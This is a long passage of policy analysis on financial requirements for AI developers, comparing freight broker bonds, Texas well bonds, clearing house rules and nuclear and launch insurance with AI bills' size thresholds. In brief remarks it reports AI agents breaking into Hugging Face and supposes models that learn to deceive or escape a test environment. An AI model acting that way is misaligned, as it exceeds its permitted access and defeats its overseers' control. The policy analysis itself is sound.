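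A larger bond can also help a dishonest broker. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who drive their own vehicles, values the bond because it lets them accept loads from brokers they do not know, but dishonest brokers benefit from that trust too. According to one comment that FMCSA received, sureties used to cancel a $10,000 bond after $5,000 to $7,500 of valid claims, but now wait until claims reach $35,000 to $60,000, so a dishonest broker can build up much larger debts before anyone acts. Another commenter had seen brokers buy cheap bonds, leave carriers unpaid, close, and start again under a new licence. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the way the bond works, because the $75,000 stays the same however much a broker owes. A broker that handles 50 loads a month at $2,000 to $5,000 each can owe carriers more than $100,000 at any time.

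Fraud did not visibly decline. FreightWaves reports that it has risen steeply in recent years, especially double brokering, in which someone poses as a carrier, accepts a load and secretly passes it to another carrier, who may never be paid. These figures are the industry's own estimates, and thousands of inexperienced brokers joined the market over the same period, so the figures cannot be used to work out what would have happened under a smaller bond.

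Some brokers avoided the requirement by calling themselves something else. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition (2019) complained that formerly licensed brokers had kept working as "dispatchers" without a licence or bond. The coalition had an interest in making this complaint because it wanted a lower bond, but a commenter who opposed it on the bond agreed that many dispatchers were illegal brokers. To that extent, the fall in the number of registered brokers overstates how many stopped trading, and carriers who deal with those still working without a bond have less protection than they had under the $10,000 bond.

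FMCSA has since tightened enforcement. A trust fund may now hold only cash, Treasury bonds and letters of credit from federally insured institutions. Since 16 January 2026, a broker whose security falls below $75,000 has had seven business days after a notice to restore it before FMCSA suspends its licence, according to The Trucker's *How the latest FMCSA rule will help stop brokers, freight forwarders from* (2026). FMCSA estimated beforehand that the rule on trust funds could force out at most 17% of brokers, but expected most or all of those affected to raise the money in time. It gave them two years, whereas brokers in 2013 had about fifteen months between the new law and the deadline.

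### Why the small brokers got no exemption

In 2021, FMCSA refused a five-year exemption for brokers with less than $15.01 million in annual revenue. The American Trucking Associations had argued that an exemption would remove protection where carriers needed it most, in dealings with brokers who turn out to be short of money. FMCSA also doubted that the exemption would be narrow, since small businesses dominate the industry. Exempting small firms makes sense if they do little harm, but small brokers are more likely than large ones not to pay, even though each owes less.

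In response to an earlier request, one commenter suggested a compromise in which established brokers with good histories would start at $20,000 and increase the amount in manageable steps. Another suggested $25,000 at first, with large brokers paying an additional $25,000 for each of their agents. FMCSA could adopt neither, because Congress had written $75,000 into the statute. In 2010, when FMCSA itself chose the amount for brokers of household goods, it set $25,000. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition says FMCSA did so because it thought anything higher would harm competition. If a legislature put one figure in a law for AI developers, the regulator would similarly be unable to correct it.

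The bond pays only freight bills, so even a perfectly enforced one would not help someone injured by a badly chosen carrier's truck. FreightWaves' *The freight Broker insurance gap is now real* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has unanimously ruled that people can sue brokers for negligence in choosing a carrier, and that no federal rule requires brokers to insure against such claims. It puts the median of the very large verdicts in trucking cases at $36 million, 480 times the bond. A regulator can therefore learn a good deal from the freight case about how firms respond to a flat minimum, but almost nothing about whether the money protects outsiders.

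### Texas oil and gas producers

Oil and gas wells can blow out or contaminate groundwater, harming people who have no dealings with the producer. The producer must also plug each well at the end of its life. If it goes bankrupt first, it escapes much of the bill. A 2001 Texas law required producers to post bonds against these costs. A producer could cover all its wells with a single bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, or $250,000 for 100 or more.

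This requirement was graded, but it was still higher for small producers relative to their size. A firm with ten wells had to cover $2,500 per well, while one with 1,000 wells had to cover $250. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set each producer's bond premium based on its ability to pay for environmental damage and its history of safe operation. A small firm with a clean record therefore had an advantage over one with a bad record.

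In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the law's effect. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly operating licences, and renewal dates were spread across the year. In any month, some firms already needed a bond while similar firms did not. A change in the oil price would have affected both groups, so Boomhower could compare them without mistaking its effect for the law's. This is much stronger evidence than a count of freight brokers before and after a deadline.

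Among small producers, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Most of the rest had come from wells that were expensive to run, whose damage and other costs to society may have exceeded the value of their oil and gas. An earlier version of the study estimated that about 5% of producers exited immediately, mostly small firms and disproportionately ones with poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average.

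The result supports Shavell's prediction about judgment-proof firms. It also counters small firms' common objection that a requirement must be too high if it drives some of them out. Society can gain when a business closes if it was profitable only because someone else would pay for its accidents. Boomhower's results also suggest that Texas mostly avoided the danger Shavell had warned of, shutting out worthwhile small firms, probably in part because producers only had to afford a premium, not the whole sum.

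A flat minimum might have worked less well. If Texas had required a $250,000 bond from every producer, one with ten wells would have needed a bond ten times as large as it actually did, and many careful producers might have left along with the careless ones. Boomhower's study can't show how many, because Texas did not try a flat minimum.

### A limit on the minimum for clearing houses

Regulators have sometimes stepped in because a minimum was too high. A firm that isn't a member of a clearing house for swaps must trade through a member, often a large bank that competes with it for customers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required many swaps to go through a clearing house, which made membership more important. SwapClear, the main clearing house for interest-rate swaps, had required members to have $5 billion of capital and a swap portfolio of $1 trillion. Only the largest banks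 could meet both conditions.

Rule 39.12 in the CFTC's *Derivatives Clearing Organization General Provisions and Core Principles* (2011) stopped clearing houses from requiring a minimum of more than $50 million in capital from firms that want to clear swaps, or making membership depend on the size of a firm's swap portfolio. Clearing houses must instead make capital requirements rise with the risk that each member brings. Under the old test, a firm with $4.9 billion in capital could not join, but now a firm with $60 million can join and hold small positions.

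Clearing houses have a serious reason to want strong members: if one fails, the others share any loss that its own money does not cover, and they may have to take over its trades within hours. A small firm may have neither the capital nor the traders to do this. The CFTC tried to address this by requiring members to have enough financial resources for "extreme but plausible market conditions", so a member with large positions still needs far more than $50 million.

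A dissenting commissioner thought the cap would be hard to police. In the CFTC's *Statement of Dissent, Final Rulemaking On Derivatives Clearing Organizations*, the commissioner asked how the agency would distinguish an increase made because of risk from an attempt to get round the $50 million limit and keep competitors out. The commissioner's example was ICE Clear Credit, which had recently lowered its minimum to $100 million but added another requirement at the same time. A small firm that meets the lower minimum might also still be unable to afford the staff, the systems and its share of the common fund against defaults.

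The SEC took a different approach in a rule on securities dealers. Some firms that trade very fast with their own money had become important in markets such as the one for US Treasury bonds, without registering as dealers. *Further Definition of "As a Part of a Regular Business"* (2024) would have made more of them register and therefore comply with the net capital rule. The SEC argued that this would make markets more stable and put the firms on an equal footing with registered dealers. The rule's new test exempted anyone with less than $50 million in assets, but a smaller firm could still count as a dealer under the older case law. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in November 2024, before firms had to comply, so its effect on firms near the threshold remains unknown.

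### Exit, concentration and harm among AI developers

The number of freight brokers recovered within about six years because almost anyone can enter the business. FreightWaves puts the application fee at $300 and a bond for someone with decent credit at $700 to $1,500 a year. A frontier AI developer needs hundreds of millions of dollars and researchers who are hard to hire. If a minimum drove such a firm out, another might not replace it for years. But a minimum is also less likely to drive it out, because a reserve or premium would be small compared with its other costs. Firms that adapt existing models are more like the brokers, and a frontier minimum that accidentally covered them could quickly drive many of them out.

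Developers would probably pay different prices for the same bond, as brokers did. Suppose every frontier developer had to post a $100 million bond, and sureties charged the two rates that Werner and Cuthbertson paid. The strongest developer would pay about $450,000 a year and the weakest about $4.7 million. Sureties would also want collateral, and they might refuse the weakest firm. The rates for AI could be very different, but a surety would still base its price on the developer's ability to repay it, which has little to do with how carefully the developer tests its models.

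The number of firms is a poor measure of concentration. If the brokers who left in 2013 moved little freight, the large brokers' market shares hardly changed. The large brokers' opponents predicted that shippers would pay more, and later claimed that consumer prices had risen and truckers' rates had fallen. Brokers with more market power could cause both changes by charging shippers more and paying truckers less. FMCSA rejected the claim because the association offered no proof that the bond had caused either change. That was fair, but the agency did not measure brokers' margins itself.

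In Texas, production moved to larger firms. This probably did little harm to buyers, because oil prices depend on a world market where no Texas producer has much influence. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and losing even one or two could leave customers with noticeably fewer choices and higher prices. Concentration could therefore be the greatest harm from a badly chosen minimum in AI, though it was a minor one in both industries for which there are figures.

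The gain in Texas also depended on the larger firms having better environmental records than the firms they replaced. Nobody has shown that larger AI developers have better safety records than smaller ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the largest developers. Large developers have more staff for testing and security, but they also train the most capable models and run far more copies of them, so moving work from a small developer to a large one could reduce or increase the risk.

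Insurers in Texas could look at a producer's record of spills and violations, and Boomhower could later check whether that record improved. AI developers have a much shorter record, and the disasters that most worry legislators have not happened. A regulator could at least avoid what happened with FMCSA, where nobody could say ten years later how much good the bond had done. It could start collecting reports of incidents, claims and unpaid losses from developers of every size a year or two before the financial requirement takes effect, then phase the requirement in on staggered dates, as Texas did.

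## How could the size of an AI developer be measured?

American laws and bills measure a developer's size mainly by its revenue, usually after checking how much computing power it used to train a model. Some 2026 proposals also count spending on AI research. For a financial requirement, research spending by the whole corporate group is probably the best single measure, because a developer spends heavily before it has any revenue or users. But any measure of size would miss a small firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and such a firm is the least able to pay for the damage.

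### Thresholds in laws and proposals

| Law or proposal | Computing power | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Law; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | No test | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Has trained a frontier model | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
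| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Basis of a private draft bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Introduced; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | The same |
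| National AI Charter Act | No test reported | Company value of $1 billion | Outline, not yet a bill |

Only the charter proposal in the last row would tie a licence to the size of the firm. The other thresholds determine which safety and reporting duties a developer has.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California adds the computing power used for any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) to that used for the original training run. A developer qualifies as soon as it starts a run in which it intends to use enough computing power.

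The European Union sets its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy Summary*, an unofficial proposal for a federal law, would use both thresholds, with basic reports starting at 10^25 operations and full disclosure at 10^26. It adds thresholds of $100 million a year in AI revenue or more than 1 million American users, and is the only one of these proposals to count users.

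In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used the states' revenue figure of $500 million in their draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer that crosses this threshold would take on most of the safety duties at once, from publishing a safety framework to hiring a licensed auditor. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms the threshold would cover.

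Anthropic's framework, published in the same month, would apply to developers of very large models that either earned enough from AI or spent enough on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily on AI research but sells nothing. Baker Botts does not say whether the draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress keeps these thresholds.

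### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing their draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and replaced the single revenue threshold. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new requirements as tiered by developer size. The lowest tier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no financial test and covers anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

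Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large developers must also let a licensed verification organisation assess them continuously.

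The government's power to suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk applies to developers of any size. A developer that defied a suspension order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, a firm with $50 million in assets would be unable to pay further penalties after five days, though wilful violations would also be crimes.

The revenue and spending tests both count the whole group's total over the previous 36 months. The revenue threshold for a large developer is therefore less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' figure. The spending threshold averages $333 million a year, so in most cases a developer will count as large because of its spending. The bill counts spending on development, training, security and evaluation, whether the firm's accounts treat it as a yearly expense or as an investment, so a developer could not reduce its total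 by changing its accounting.

A new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The sponsors presumably expect computing power to get cheaper, which would bring ordinary firms above 10^26 operations. Under the bill, the under secretary would also have to consider more efficient training methods, which would be a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that.

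The bill had made little visible progress by December 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported later in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible. On 1 December, however, Lau and colleagues reported that he had not yet agreed to Trahan's rewrite. None of the changes they list concerns the thresholds. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so any later version would have to be introduced afresh.

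### Measuring the developer instead of the model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm that has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties, however much it spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead cover large developers as organisations. They note that only five to ten American companies build the most capable systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They add that, because experts disagree about what dangers these systems will pose and how to measure them, the law's main task for now is to get information from those companies.

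Their next premise is that computing power is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one.

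The total is also hard to define. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, restart a run that failed, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide whether each of these counts, and states might decide differently.

A law could avoid such questions by covering any company that finds a dangerous property in its model, such as a tendency to deceive people, but companies could then stay outside the law by not testing for that property. Rules on how customers use AI would not solve the problem either, because a model may learn during training to deceive, and few customers could detect it. Such rules also affect far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

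They then point out that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. It may let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of a model. American law often regulates the firm when risk depends on daily conduct. A bank can become unsafe overnight if its controls fail, whereas a manufacturer's conduct rarely makes a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so legislators would not have to revise the threshold as often.

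From these premises they conclude that whether the law applies should depend on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because this test includes planned spending, it could apply before a new company's first large training run, as a licence should. They also accept mixed tests as a sensible intermediate step, such as a law that places duties on a whole company once it has trained a single model above 10^26 operations.

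A developer could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several companies, so that none reaches the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, bankruptcy and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such an attempt would be easy to spot. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller firms, though they argue that regulating the leading companies would still be necessary. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

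A high threshold exempts small companies, which is a worse problem for a financial requirement than for safety duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the exemption an advantage, and for paperwork and inspections it is. But Shavell showed that liability fails to deter firms with few assets, so a financial requirement most needs to cover those firms. A $1 billion spending threshold would mostly cover developers that can already pay for a good deal of harm. A legislature that accepted the rest of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument could still set a much lower threshold for the financial requirement.

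### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | How it goes out of date | How a firm could stay below a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales, and roughly how much customers use the models | Last year's figure is too low for a fast-growing firm | Postpone sales, or give the product away |
| Research spending | A serious effort to reach the frontier | Training gets cheaper | Have a partner pay for the chips |
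| Market value | What investors expect the firm to earn | It can change within days | Borrow money instead of selling shares |
| Training compute | Roughly how capable a model is | Developers find more efficient methods | Stop just short, and let the model think longer when it answers |
| Number of users | How many people one failure could reach | A popular release can multiply it | Sell through other companies |

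Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because companies already report it for tax, but it is a weak guide to what a developer could pay. A developer with $500 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending may have nothing left to compensate victims. Total revenue also includes sales that have nothing to do with AI, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would count as a large frontier developer. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI, but it would be hard to determine how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from the AI that helps answer searches.

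Spending is harder to separate than revenue because the same chips can both train models and serve customers. A developer near the threshold would want to assign as much of the chips' cost as possible to serving customers. Another drawback of the FRONTIER Act is that it counts security and evaluation, so a developer that had spent $990 million would count as large after spending another $10 million on protecting its models from theft. Congress could leave safety work out of the total, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

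The number of users matters most for failures that affect everyone at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a system used by hundreds of millions of people to a large bank, because one successful attack on it could disrupt businesses throughout the economy. Saxena reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 1 billion people regularly use its products, a thousand times the threshold that Aipolis proposes. But a model in internal use, such as the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face, has no outside users, so this measure would not count it.

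Market value is the least stable measure. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in value within days of its chief executive's resignation in November 2026. Its chips were still as powerful as before. A private company has no daily share price, and its last valuation may date from a funding round a year earlier. However, a high valuation suggests that a company could raise capital if a regulator required it to.

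### A charter from Congress for companies worth $1 billion

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would nonetheless use market value to decide who grants the licence. Under the framework described in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026), every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. The framework combines a charter modelled on those of national banks with the kind of testing that the government requires for nuclear materials. The charter would in effect be a licence, since companies that did not comply or that endangered the public would have to shut down.

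Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a size rule based on what a company is worth. Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller ones. Charters would need renewed approval every ten years. The conditions include board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate, quarterly safety certificates that executives sign under penalty of perjury, and shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger. The article mentions no lighter conditions for companies below $1 billion, so size would apparently change little besides who approves the charter.

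Jayapal argues that AI's harms to privacy, children, workers and competition have common causes, and that writing a separate law for each harm lets companies block those laws one at a time. Her Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), makes a similar case without mentioning the $1 billion threshold, which suggests that the threshold is not central to her plan.

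Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital that adapts a published model to summarise its records would need a charter. The framework also does not explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Broadband Breakfast's account gives no method for valuing a private company and no rule for one that passes $1 billion halfway through a ten-year charter. It mentions charter fees, which would fund the authority, but no capital, bond or insurance requirements.

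A threshold of $1 billion in company value is low for a frontier developer. If investors pay $500 million for a fifth of a start-up, they value it at $2.5 billion. A start-up that raised $500 million on those terms to train its first model would therefore need the approval of Congress, as Alphabet would.

### Four hard cases

Four imaginary developers show how much the choice of measure matters:

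- The independent laboratory has no revenue. It spent $3 billion on research in three years, half of it in the last year, used 2 × 10^26 operations for its largest model and is worth $20 billion.
- The subsidiary is identical, except that it belongs to a group with $100 billion in annual revenue.
- The cheap trainer earns $10 million a year and spent $150 million in three years. It built a highly capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations and is worth $900 million.
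- The open publisher also earns $10 million a year. It spent $400 million in three years on a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, published the weights and is worth $3 billion.

| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Charter framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Covered | Congress decides |
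| Subsidiary | Large | Large or very large | Covered | Unclear |
| Cheap trainer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | New authority decides |
| Open publisher | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Not covered | Congress decides |

The independent laboratory falls outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers because the bill requires a developer to meet both a spending test and a revenue test. Its $3 billion of spending is three times the threshold for a large developer, but it would also need more than $50 million in revenue. The subsidiary does the same work and spends the same amount, but it qualifies because its parent's revenue counts. A financial requirement based on this test would therefore apply to the laboratory with a rich owner but not to the independent one. Congress could correct this by dropping the revenue test or by making either test sufficient,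 as Anthropic does.

Counting the parent's revenue puts the subsidiary in the right tier, but it does not make the parent's money available to victims. Limited liability would normally protect the parent if the subsidiary caused a disaster and went bankrupt. To make that money available, the regulator would have to require the parent to hold the capital or guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may also have a gap. It refers only to control "through an intermediary", whereas such definitions usually cover direct control too. Read literally, it could exclude a parent company that owned the laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake and would be easy to fix.

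Jayapal's framework would break up some of these groups. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. For a group that could stay together, it is unclear whether the $1 billion refers to the AI business or to the whole group.

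The developer that trains its model cheaply falls below every American compute threshold, although it exceeds the EU's. Its model could still be among the best. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-5 took only about twice as many operations. Lowering an American threshold to 10^25 operations would cover this developer, along with many whose models are less capable. No revenue or spending test could cover it without also covering ordinary start-ups.

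Revenue and user numbers are poor measures of the size of a developer that publishes its model's weights, because other people run the model on their own computers, and one company could serve millions of customers from a single downloaded copy. Training compute still works because it doesn't depend on who runs the model. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, a change large enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

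The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing power, so a hospital that spent $10,000 adapting the open publisher's model could appear to have trained a frontier model. California's definition is clearer because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A financial requirement would need California's wording to exclude businesses that only adapt a published model.

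### The jump at a threshold

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hold $100 million in capital, and that tying up this money costs it 10% a year, or $10 million. A developer on course for $520 million in revenue might make a profit of $4 million on the last $20 million of sales, so it would do better to turn those sales away or postpone them until January. The same requirement could discourage a merger between two developers that are each just below the threshold.

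Measuring size over several years makes such timing less useful, because a sale that slips into January still counts in the average for the next three years. It also stops a single unusual contract from moving a developer into a higher tier for one year. But an average responds slowly to growth. Suppose the threshold were an average of $500 million over three years. A developer that earned nothing in the first year, $100 million in the second and $1 billion in the third would average $367 million and stay below the threshold, although its latest revenue was twice that amount.

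The FRONTIER Act reduces this delay by setting a low revenue threshold and recalculating the totals every month. Its long window could also keep a failing developer in its tier for a year or two after it stopped spending. This is useful because a financial requirement with the same window would keep the reserve in place for an orderly shutdown.

A phase-in gives developers time to prepare without changing the final amount. Under the FRONTIER Act, a newly large developer would have at least 90 days to publish its safety framework and hire its first auditor. That may be long enough for those tasks, but raising $100 million can take longer, and investors who know the deadline can insist on harsh terms. A regulator could instead require $25 million after 90 days and another $25 million at the end of each of the next three quarters.

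Victims would have less money to claim against during that first year, when the developer might already be running its most capable model. The regulator could mostly avoid this problem by measuring planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does. A developer that expected to cross the threshold next spring would then start to build its reserve before the training run began.

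## How could the requirement be tiered: by size, by possible harm, or through a sponsor?

A legislature could base an AI developer's financial requirement on the firm's size or on the harm its models could do. Small firms can meet a requirement based on size, but it is lowest for the firms least able to pay for a disaster. A requirement based on possible harm can exceed what a small firm would earn in twenty years. American law bases the requirements for nuclear reactors and rocket launches on possible harm, and several writers have proposed adapting the nuclear rules to AI.

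### Three developers and three schedules

The amounts here are illustrative, and no law or bill proposes them. Three hypothetical developers have yearly revenue of $20 million, $600 million and $60 billion. Revenue is the measure of size here because it keeps the arithmetic simple, although research spending would usually be a better one. The table compares a uniform floor of $500 million, a three-step schedule, and the sliding scale that American states use for money transmitters, with its percentages applied to revenue instead of assets.

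| Yearly revenue | Uniform floor | Three steps | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $500 million (25 times revenue) | $5 million (25%) | $0.6 million (3%) |
| $600 million | $500 million (83%) | $50 million (8.3%) | $13 million (2.2%) |
| $60 billion | $500 million (0.8%) | $1 billion (1.7%) | $316 million (0.5%) |

The uniform floor equals 25 years of revenue for the smallest developer and about three days for the largest. It would probably exclude the smallest, strain the middle one and make no difference to the largest.

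The three-step schedule requires $5 million from a developer with less than $100 million in revenue, $50 million from one with between $100 million and $10 billion, and $1 billion from any developer with more. A developer that passes $100 million must set aside another $45 million. If tying up money costs it 10% a year, crossing the boundary costs $4.5 million a year, or 4.5% of its revenue. At the $10 billion boundary, the extra $950 million costs $95 million a year but is less than 1% of revenue, so the lower boundary is harder to cross.

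The sliding scale avoids such jumps, but the largest developer needs only about 530 times as much capital as the smallest, despite having 3,000 times the revenue.

### When all three models are equally dangerous

Suppose that each of the three developers has a model with a 1% chance a year of causing $1 billion of harm. On the sliding scale, the smallest developer would hold $600,000, less than a thousandth of the damage. The largest would hold $316 million, although the requirement would change its behaviour least, because it takes in $1 billion about every six days and almost certainly has more than that to lose already.

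$600,000 also wouldn't make the smallest developer more careful, because the precaution in the earlier example paid for itself only with more than $400 million at stake.

A fault in the largest developer's model would probably do more harm than one in a smaller developer's model, because far more customers use it. But a developer's size is a poor guide to how much harm could come from a stolen model or from an agent that escapes its test environment.

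If the law based the requirement on possible harm alone, it would require the same sum from all three developers, which would have the same effect on the smallest firm as a uniform floor. Small firms could therefore get licensed under such a rule only if they could meet it with something that costs less than their own capital.

### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry has had such a rule since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act became law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requires operators of large reactors to have two layers of cover, the first of which is $500 million of private insurance for each site. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover.

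The second layer costs operators little until there is an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the law charges the excess to operators in equal shares for each reactor with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* limits the charge to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, and to $24.7 million in any one year. With 95 reactors, the layer could raise about $15 billion.

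Suppose an accident caused $5 billion of damage. The insurer would pay $500 million, and each reactor's operator would owe about $47 million of the rest, spread over two years. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million, even if its own reactors were all perfectly safe. If the insurance and the operators' payments ran out, operators would pay a surcharge of up to 5%, bringing the total available to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more relief.

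A firm that promises to pay after an accident may have no money by then, so each operator must show every year that it could pay its share. It can do this with, for example, a surety bond, a bank's letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property.

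The first layer worked well in its best-known test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available and began advancing living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the other operators never had to contribute. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, which suggests that a fund for AI victims might have to last more than two decades.

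Small reactors need much less. The requirement is $1 million for a reactor that may run at up to 10 kilowatts of heat, $1.5 million for one of up to a megawatt, and $2.5 million for most of those of up to 10 megawatts. For reactors between these and the large power plants, the NRC uses a formula:

*requirement* = $185 × *maximum power in kilowatts of heat* × *population factor*

The population factor runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the number of people nearby, counting those close to the reactor much more heavily. The operator of a reactor that produces 100 megawatts of heat and has almost no neighbours would need $18.5 million. If a town of 40,000 people stood five miles away, the factor would be 1.2 and the operator would need $22.2 million. The requirement is at least $4.5 million and at most $74 million, whatever the formula gives.

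Under these rules, the required cover does not depend on the owner's revenue, so a start-up and a large utility need the same cover for the same reactor. Either can lower the requirement by accepting a licence for less power. An AI version could replace power with a measure of what a model can do, and the number of neighbours with the number of people or critical systems the model can reach.

Measuring danger by power has a weakness that could easily recur in AI rules. The government used to sell nuclear operators further cover for a fee equal to a plant's maximum output multiplied by a fixed amount. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant, so the fee did nothing to encourage safer operation. A requirement based on training compute would similarly reward a developer for training a smaller model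 but not for guarding it better. The NRC is moving away from power in another part of its work. Its slides describe a proposed licensing rule for very small reactors under which designs would qualify based on their safety characteristics instead of their output.

### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a separate insurance requirement for each commercial launch it licenses. It starts from the maximum probable loss, the largest loss it could reasonably expect the launch to cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* counts a loss to outsiders as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For government property and staff involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000.

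The operator must then buy insurance for that loss, up to $500 million for outsiders and $100 million for government property. If the world's insurers offer less than that at a reasonable cost, the operator has to buy only what they offer. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) explains that the government may pay successful claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or more than twice that in today's dollars. This arrangement was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that a defence bill extended it to September 2028.

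A small company and SpaceX, which carries out most American launches, would need the same insurance to send the same rocket along the same path. Cover for a launch into orbit can usually end 30 days after ignition or payload release, so the small company pays a premium for only a few weeks of risk. An AI developer would need cover for as long as anyone could use its model, which might be indefinitely if it published the weights.

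The launch rules are also unusually strict about paying victims. The insurer must pay even if the operator breaks the terms of the policy, stops paying premiums or goes bankrupt, and it cannot recover the money from the operator afterwards. A hospital harmed by an AI agent would benefit from the same terms. But Trout lists the power to refuse such claims among the tools insurers use to keep customers careful, so an AI insurer that had to pay regardless would need to inspect developers more closely beforehand.

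### Could anyone estimate the loss for an AI model?

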